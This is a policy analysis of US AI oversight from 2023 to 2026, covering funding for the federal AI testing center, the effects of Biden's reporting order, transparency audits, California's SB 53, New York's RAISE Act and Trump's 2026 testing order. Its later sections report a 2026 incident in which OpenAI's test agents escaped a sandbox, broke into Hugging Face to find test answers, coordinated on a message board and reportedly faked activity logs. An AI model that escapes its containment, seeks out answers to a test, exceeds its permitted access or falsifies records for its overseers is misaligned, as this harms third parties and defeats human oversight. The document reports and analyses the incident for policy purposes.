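Trump kept the institute but changed its purpose. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the innovation policy group SSTI, CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for testing and research, and to make voluntary agreements with developers.

For fiscal 2026, Congress again allowed the center "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The same law increased NIST's total funding, but almost all of the increase was for local projects, and funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the law for a "major increase" for NIST and BIS.

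NIST's research staff also shrank, from the equivalent of 2,490 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 to 2,218 in fiscal 2025. AI did better than most subjects. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 AI positions for 2026, compared with 28 in the request two years earlier, though some may have moved from other headings when NIST rearranged its budget categories. The 93 positions cover all of NIST's AI work, and the center would have had about 18 of them if its share of staff matched its share of the money.

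By 2026, both parties accepted that the center needed more resources. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that it could "certainly benefit" from them, FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed raising the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's other research. In June, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorize funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. The September stopgap law kept agencies at their 2026 funding levels, so the center has not received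 the proposed increase.

BIS fared better. In its 2027 budget, the U.S. Government proposed the largest investment in the bureau's history. The money would pay for law enforcement officers and for investigations of whether imports threaten national security, neither of which would help anyone judge a safety test.

The center also kept losing its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, ran the institute for its first year and left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Representative Ro Khanna described this history in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Khanna (2026)), and wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. The Commerce Department told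 CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the center temporarily.

By October the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money. If the critics are right, a larger budget would not solve the problem, because the public gains little from more tests if officials suppress the results.

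### Lost capacity and the June 2026 order

Critics made similar complaints about Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. He gave the main job of designing the tests to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's computer networks. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that critics called the order's reassurances "performative", and said in its headline that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, had gutted the security teams.

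The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes the fullest case that the agencies lacked staff, leaders and expertise. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and the agency had no Senate-confirmed leader. The National Security Agency had kept most of its money but lost its leadership in a purge. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to direct work on AI risks across the government. Trump's order included no plan for how CISA or the National Security Agency would staff the tests. MeriTalk reports that CISA had lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025 and that the administration wanted to cut another $707 million from its budget.

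These numbers are good evidence that CISA had become weaker, but less direct evidence about the tests. CISA mostly helps organizations such as hospitals and utilities defend their networks, so the cuts may do the most damage after a test, when someone has to warn thousands of operators about a flaw and help them fix it. The Brennan Center similarly argues that testing and sharing threat information will not prevent a catastrophe by themselves.

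### What a small team can do

A defender of the institute could reply that a few good testers are enough if companies cooperate. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). Testers then don't have to spend weeks getting around the safeguards and can measure what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies join the evaluations, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Other agencies pay those specialists, so the $10 million understates what the government spends on testing. The center itself may spend less than $10 million, since the figure is given as "up to" that amount.

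Britain's AI Security Institute is better evidence for this reply. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls it highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release and has recruited leading technical experts, although it pays less than private companies. But it had far more money than the American institute, so its success does not show that $10 million is enough. It also has no legal power to make a company share a model, and the paper warns that its access to unreleased models has come under threat. A bigger budget would have left the American institute just as dependent on developers' goodwill.

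Compulsory reports could have made a small team more useful. With advance notice of training runs under BIS's proposed quarterly reporting rule, the institute could have asked for access early and assigned its few testers to the models whose reports looked most worrying. A developer could still have refused access, but Raimondo would at least have known which model her staff had not tested. The department would have needed a finished rule and a way to pass the reports from BIS to the institute, and neither would have required a large appropriation.

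## Developers' observed conduct, 2023 to 2025

The reporting duty might have changed what developers did even if few officials could check the reports. A company that has to describe its security to the government may fix an embarrassing weakness before it reports. The best evidence of such an effect would be an account of a developer deciding something differently because it had to report. The public record consists mostly of official statements, studies of what companies publish, and dates, which are weaker evidence.

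### What would count as an effect

Four kinds of change would matter:

- a developer runs a safety test that it would otherwise have skipped
- it protects its model weights better
- it delays a release, or changes the model before releasing it
- it tells the government or the public more than it would have

Each of these requires a comparison with what the company would have done without the order, which nobody can observe. A biological-weapons test in 2024 doesn't by itself show that the order had an effect. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and in September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the same companies ran similar tests a year later, the simplest explanation is that they were continuing an existing practice.

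Researchers can hardly use the normal method here, which is to compare companies that a rule covered with similar companies that it did not. Probably only one or two developers trained a general-purpose model above the threshold before the revocation, and BIS did not name the companies it surveyed. The reports were secret, and the developers most likely to have received the survey also faced several other pressures at the time.

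| Date | Pressure on developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments at the White House; eight more join in September, and Apple in July 2024 | Voluntary |
| January 2024 | BIS sends its survey under the order | Mandatory |
| May 2024 | Companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to testing by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary |
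| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, which the governor vetoes in September | None, since it never became law |
| August 2025 | The European Union's duties for general-purpose models begin | Mandatory in the EU, with penalties a year later |

Several other influences pushed companies in the same direction as the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says the order "built on" the voluntary commitments. A company that tested a model before release in 2024 may simply have been keeping the commitment it made in July 2023.

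In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set limits on acceptable risk, and the company would not develop or release a model it could not keep within them. These commitments went further than the order. The signatories included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. SB 1047 would have gone further still, by requiring developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and forbidding them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Any developer that expected the bill to pass had a reason to prepare, regardless of Biden's order.

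### What officials said about the reports

The most direct evidence on compliance comes from two statements for the order's first anniversary. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) states that developers had "notified the Department of Commerce" of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains the same sentence, so it isn't independent confirmation.

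Given these statements, at least some companies probably answered the survey on all of its main subjects. BIS asked about planned training runs and computing clusters, which the July 2023 commitments had left out, and officials later said they had received the answers. The survey therefore probably had a modest effect, giving the government information that it would not have received through the commitments alone, although developers that already worked closely with officials may have told them some of this informally.

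The claim about red-team results is harder to interpret. If almost no model in use had passed the threshold, as BIS wrote in the Federal Register, companies would have had few test results for reportable models. They may have sent results for smaller models because the survey asked for them or because they wanted to cooperate. If so, officials received more than the order's interim threshold required. Officials would still have had trouble comparing companies because, as Carrier Management noted in January 2024, companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

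Neither statement names a company, gives a response rate or describes a decision that a report changed. The administration was listing its successes six days before a presidential election, so it had good reason to mention any model that officials had helped make safer. The fact that it mentioned none is weak evidence that none existed, because the confidentiality rules could have kept officials from discussing one. A developer that had added a safeguard after a call from BIS would also have had little reason to publicize it.

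Kaushik had feared that developers would train smaller models to avoid the duty, but the cost of building the necessary clusters is a better explanation for the late arrival of models large enough to fall under it. Grok-3 came out a few weeks after the revocation, which seems to suggest avoidance, but xAI must have started training it before the election, when it could not have known that the duty would end. Delaying the release would not have avoided the duty either, because the duty applied to training.

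### An audit of the White House commitments

Evidence on individual companies has to come from the voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored the sixteen signatories on what each had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before the revocation. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

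The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not test whether signing had changed anything. The audit is even weaker evidence of the effect of the order, which was issued three months after the first commitments.

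Public evidence could easily miss an effect of the order. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government, because of the two companies' agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Yet the White House had announced two months earlier that developers were reporting to the Commerce Department. A company could have answered every question from BIS and still scored zero on this indicator, because the researchers counted only what companies had said in public.

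The same problem affects security, where the order might have done some good. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, including Meta and Inflection from the original seven. (The paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic said it had a program for detecting threats from its own staff. The order required developers to report on how they protected weights, and some may have improved their protection before reporting. But companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security.

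Companies' own accounts are not much more help. Wang and colleagues describe an MIT Technology Review article from the first anniversary of the commitments. The journalist asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. They pointed to red-teaming, watermarks and spending on safety research, but offered less evidence of information sharing. Their clearest promise before the order was also about red-teaming, so their progress on it doesn't help separate the order's effect from the promise's.

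### Government tests of unreleased models

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

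The first published result covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested the model before its release in October 2024. They ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how they set the model up to act as an agent and how many times they repeated each task. They later jointly tested OpenAI's o1, also before release, according to UK AISI.

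The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes "significant shortcomings" in the Sonnet report's results on both biology and safeguards. If that reading is right, the tests gave officials useful information. But Anthropic had already released the model when the results came out on 19 November, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Outsiders could not compare the released model with the version the testers first received, so they could not tell whether Anthropic had changed anything in response to the tests.

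These safety tests would not have taken place in that form without the US government. They are better evidence that Biden's AI policy as a whole had an effect than that the reporting duty did, because the administration set up the institute as part of the same program as the order and could have done so without section 4.2(a). The order's other sections had similar results. For example, by October 2024 the Energy Department had used its new evaluation tools to test whether models increased nuclear risks. Both agencies could run such tests without requiring reports from developers.

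Britain's experience is the best reason to doubt that the duty was necessary. Its institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, two months before the American agreements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that the new work would build on that test. Britain had no law requiring developers to report anything of this kind, but the institute said it had conducted "several pre-deployment tests" since November 2023 (UK AISI). So at least some developers would let a government test their models even where no law required them to report.

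It is less clear how much the British learned. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the British shared their results with the American institute, but infers from Anthropic's description that they had only shallow access to the model. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. Testers who have to work through the public safeguards may miss an ability that users discover later, so a test that relies on voluntary access may not be very informative.

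California's SB 1047 may also have influenced the agreements. Campus Technology noted that state legislators were about to vote on the bill when the companies signed. A company that wanted to defeat it could cite its federal agreement as proof that state regulation was unnecessary. This explanation fits OpenAI, which opposed the bill and argued for federal rules, better than Anthropic, which had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The reporting duty may also have made both companies more willing to sign, since a developer that has to report its own test results gives up less secrecy by letting the government run more tests. No public evidence shows how much either factor mattered to either company.

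### Testing after the revocation

Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended the legal basis for compulsory reports but did not cancel the voluntary commitments or the agreements with the institute. This allows a rough before-and-after test of the reporting duty. If the duty had been keeping developers' standards up, testing and publication should have fallen after the revocation.

Government testing did not obviously decline after Biden left office. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the institute's successor access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This brought the number of major developers with such an agreement to five, up from two when Biden left. The successor had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations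 by then, some on unreleased models (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

The apparent increase in testing after the revocation probably happened because models became more capable and officials became more worried about them, not because the order had held testing back. The Trump administration was also discussing a formal review process for new models at the time, which gave companies a reason to cooperate early. These later pressures could have hidden a reduction in testing caused by the revocation. The reported total also does not show when the center ran its tests, so it is weak evidence about 2025 itself.

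### Publication before and after the order

Since October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored companies on what they publish about their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from the data and water used in training to the risks of the finished model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), shares some authors with the audit. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in 2025.

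The table gives the scores of five large American developers and three other companies. Some of the earlier scores are derived from the changes that Wan and colleagues report. One passage of their paper gives slightly lower 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta than the table does.

| Company | October 2023, just before the order | May 2024, order in force | 2025, after the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
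| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| *Average of these five* | *38* | *50* | *38* |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

The five developers' average rose by 12 points while the order was in force and fell back to its starting level after the order was revoked. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the order made developers more open.

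But changes in the method could account for much of this pattern. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 the researchers raised their standards and replaced most of the indicators, keeping nine unchanged and adding 55 entirely new ones. They also added companies that tended to score badly, such as xAI and Alibaba, and this lowered the overall average but not the average of the five.

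The largest changes in score also don't fit this theory. Mistral, a French company that the reporting duty probably never covered, lost 37 points, more than any American developer. IBM gained 31 points after the revocation, and its flagship model, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to be covered. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. Commercial pressure could also explain a general decline, since companies facing copyright suits and strong competitors have less reason to describe their data and computing power. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

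A more basic objection is that the order never required developers to publish anything, so revoking it could have reduced publication only indirectly. A company that has already written up its tests for BIS can publish a version with little extra work, and might stop doing so once it no longer has to write the report. That could apply to risk tests and security, but hardly to water use or the pay of data workers, which also affect the index.

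Of the companies the researchers contacted, 14 of 19 submitted a report in 2024, but only 7 of 23 did in 2025. This drop doesn't depend on the wording of the indicators, and it supports the view that companies became less willing to answer outsiders' questions. But two of the companies that declined gave reasons with no obvious connection to the order. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and the other said its team was too busy.

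### Safety results that came late or not at all

In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues gave a point to companies that had tested a model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only 4 of 13 earned it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Those that did not included Google (for Gemini 2.5), Amazon (Nova Premier), Meta (Llama 4) and xAI (Grok 3). Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 in 2023 but did not publish one for Llama 4.

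These gaps are consistent with a decline after the revocation but do not establish one. The researchers had merged several earlier questions about risk into this one, so no count for 2024 is directly comparable. A company could also have tested thoroughly and published nothing, perhaps for fear that bad results would help people sue it. The change at Meta is easier to date, but Meta's score fell in every part of the index, including on many subjects that BIS never asked about. A change in the company's general approach would explain that better than the loss of one federal survey.

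Grok-3's training run almost certainly passed the order's threshold while the order was in force. xAI released the model four weeks after the revocation and scored zero on all five indicators about risks and all five about safeguards. A developer could therefore fall within the order's terms and still tell the public almost nothing about safety. These scores don't show what xAI told BIS, if anything.

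Other evidence points towards more disclosure after January 2025. The audit found nothing public on weight security from 11 of 16 companies at the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies had described their measures against theft by late 2025. The two samples only partly overlap, and the researchers say that some companies disclosed their measures because they were asked about them for the index. The researchers could not compel answers, but what they obtained was public, whereas only officials could read the answers to BIS's binding survey.

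Developers also kept publishing safety frameworks and model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, among others. The deadline companies had accepted in Seoul fell three weeks after the revocation, so they had a separate reason to publish just when the order's influence should have been fading. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 from 2025 and many models from 2026. The collection shows that developers continued to publish cards, but it omits models without cards and does not show how many cards came late.

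### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

No public study has isolated an effect of the reporting duty on tests, security or releases, but there were so few developers that even a large effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Suppose the duty influenced seven developers, the number of American companies that had trained a model above a tenth of the threshold. Suppose also that the order raises each developer's chance of running a thorough biological-weapons test on its next model from 70 to 90 percent, and that the developers decide independently. Both percentages are illustrative. That would be an impressive result for a survey, since it cuts the expected number of skipped tests by two-thirds.

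Suppose researchers learn that six of the seven ran the test. The probability of exactly this result is 37 percent if the order worked and 25 percent if it did nothing. A researcher who started at even odds should now think it about 60 percent likely that the order worked, which is too weak to count as a finding. If all seven had run the test, the probability that the order worked would be 85 percent. In practice researchers have much less to go on, because nobody knows the true value of the figure assumed here to be 70 percent, and only the companies know how thorough their tests were.

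The evidence is more informative about effects visible to outsiders. If the order had caused most large developers to publish their risk results at release, Wan and colleagues would have found more than four companies doing so, unless many had stopped within months of the revocation. A cancelled release would have been hard to hide from employees, investors and journalists, though a two-week delay would not. Security improvements would have been the least visible. A developer could have doubled its spending on protecting weights in February 2024 because of the survey, and neither the audit nor the index would show it.

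The survey answers in BIS's files are the records most likely to settle the question. If the answers list tests that developers ran or security measures they adopted between receiving the survey and responding to it, researchers could compare the dates with the companies' earlier plans. For now, section 705 keeps them confidential.

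## Comparison with later US rules on penalties and pre-release access

Two years after Biden signed EO 14110, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which made large developers publish some of the safety information that BIS had collected in secret. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and in June 2026 Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government access to models before release. Critics had said EO 14110 lacked all of these measures, so the later rules give some idea of what a stronger order might have achieved.

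### Published plans and million-dollar fines

SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot treat them as separate runs, as it might have done under BIS's proposal. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

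A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to the results, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

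The developer in the biological-weapons example could still release its model under SB 53. If its framework called for such a trial, the developer would have to publish a summary of it, though it could redact details that might endanger the public. The developer would write the framework itself and could set a limit high enough to permit the release. No official would have to approve the framework or the model.

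A large developer that breaks these rules, including its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the New York law's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold.

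The table compares the fines with the cost of the 117-day, $140 million training run from the earlier examples.

| Law | Maximum fine | Training time the fine would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | $10,000 | 12 minutes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 20 hours |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 20 hours |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 2.5 days |

SB 53's $1 million fine is a hundred times larger than the one in section 705 but still trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also lacks a prison term, which was the more serious threat in section 705. The largest practical difference is that California can now fine a developer for ignoring its own safety policy, whereas a developer that did so under Biden's order and reported it truthfully had not violated the order.

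There is no evidence yet on compliance with New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office can write detailed rules. That office and the state's attorney general will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

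### Whether companies published more

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. At a hearing that August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reports. Her remark suggests that the state was not checking very closely, though it is not evidence that any company broke the law.

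Even full compliance would be weak evidence of the law's effect on the leading developers, because most of them had published safety frameworks before it applied. The legislature acknowledged these earlier frameworks in the bill's findings, but complained that not all developers were reporting consistently. An effect would be easier to see in the companies that had published least. xAI scored zero on risks and safeguards in the 2025 transparency index, so a good public risk summary for one of its 2026 models would be better evidence of an effect than another long document from Anthropic.

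Published practice got worse in one respect. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported on the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits. SB 53 permits this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law may even encourage it, since breaking a promise can now cost a company $1 million, while there is no penalty for never making one. But competition alone gave companies enough reason to drop such promises.

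The compute threshold limits coverage here too. Anthropic's co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, their release did not trigger the duty to publish a risk summary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

Much of what developers send to the state is also secret. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain either through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor can see the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the office will start publishing summary reports in 2027. Outsiders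 therefore learn little more about incidents and internal use than they did under BIS's survey.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 deals with the other gap critics had noticed, government access to the models. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, prompted the order.

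In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model is covered. By the same date, the agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

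The order refers to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", such as selected companies that run critical infrastructure, although many news reports described this as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public might get it on the same day as the banks, or weeks or months later.

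The 30 days were a compromise. CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that a May draft called for a 90-day review and that many companies wanted a shorter one because models were developing so quickly. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. A meeting of senior advisers on 1 June helped push the new version through.

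Accounts differ on whether the earlier draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes it as "90-day mandatory testing". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found the draft and the signed order very similar and called the length of access the only substantive difference. If that is right, the draft was also voluntary, and the companies won a shorter access period but did not defeat a licensing plan. The law firm's account seems more reliable because it makes a specific claim about the two texts.

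| Feature | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Mandatory reports | None; participation is voluntary |
| Which models | More than 10^26 training operations | Score on a classified test of hacking ability |
| What the government gets | Plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis", with no link to release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
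| Dangers | Several, including biological weapons and hacking | Hacking |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine or prison under the DPA | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump also added a clause, absent from Biden's order, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only limits what officials may do under that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

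Marcus's complaint about Biden's order therefore applies to Trump's as well. If NSA testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, the developer could still release it the next day. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part. Under Biden's order, officials would at least have received notice of a very large training run, but under Trump's, they may not know that a model exists until its developer approaches them.

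On the other hand, the order could produce part of what a licensing authority would have lacked in 2023. The NSA's test measures what a model can do, which gives officials a way to choose which models to cover, at least for hacking. It could catch a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which Biden's threshold would miss. Congress could later require developers to submit to the same test. But a score that makes a model "covered" only shows that officials should look at it more closely. They would still have to decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release, and outsiders cannot easily check a classified test. The test would also not help with biological weapons.

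The best evidence so far that developers will wait is that OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by thirteen days at the government's request. But the delay came before the voluntary framework was due and just after the government had restricted Anthropic's models, so it is hard to give the order much credit for it. The agencies running the program had also lost staff and leaders, so a developer that handed over a model could not be sure they would test it thoroughly within 30 days.

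### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet. The agents got out, reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems.

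An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, described by Mission Local, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said five customer datasets were accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

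OpenAI did not report the attack under SB 53, which had been in force for more than six months. A state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

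Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of that definition soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but no public evidence showed that the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage.

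The case for reporting looks better now than it did in July. In late August, after the state official had given his opinion, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is good evidence of deception. Lawyers could still dispute catastrophic risk, but Arnold and Llerena sensibly argue that a company should not have to settle such questions before it reports. The state would have learned little even from a required report, which needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

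Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. An audit might have found the weak sandbox. The ability to shut models down would have helped less, because OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

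### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older bodies of state law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models under strict control. Under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the whole community shares, he argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

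OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. Its first point has some support. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, and in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups made claims under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

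Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, the cost of eight hours of the training run in the table. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers (an illustrative number) would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

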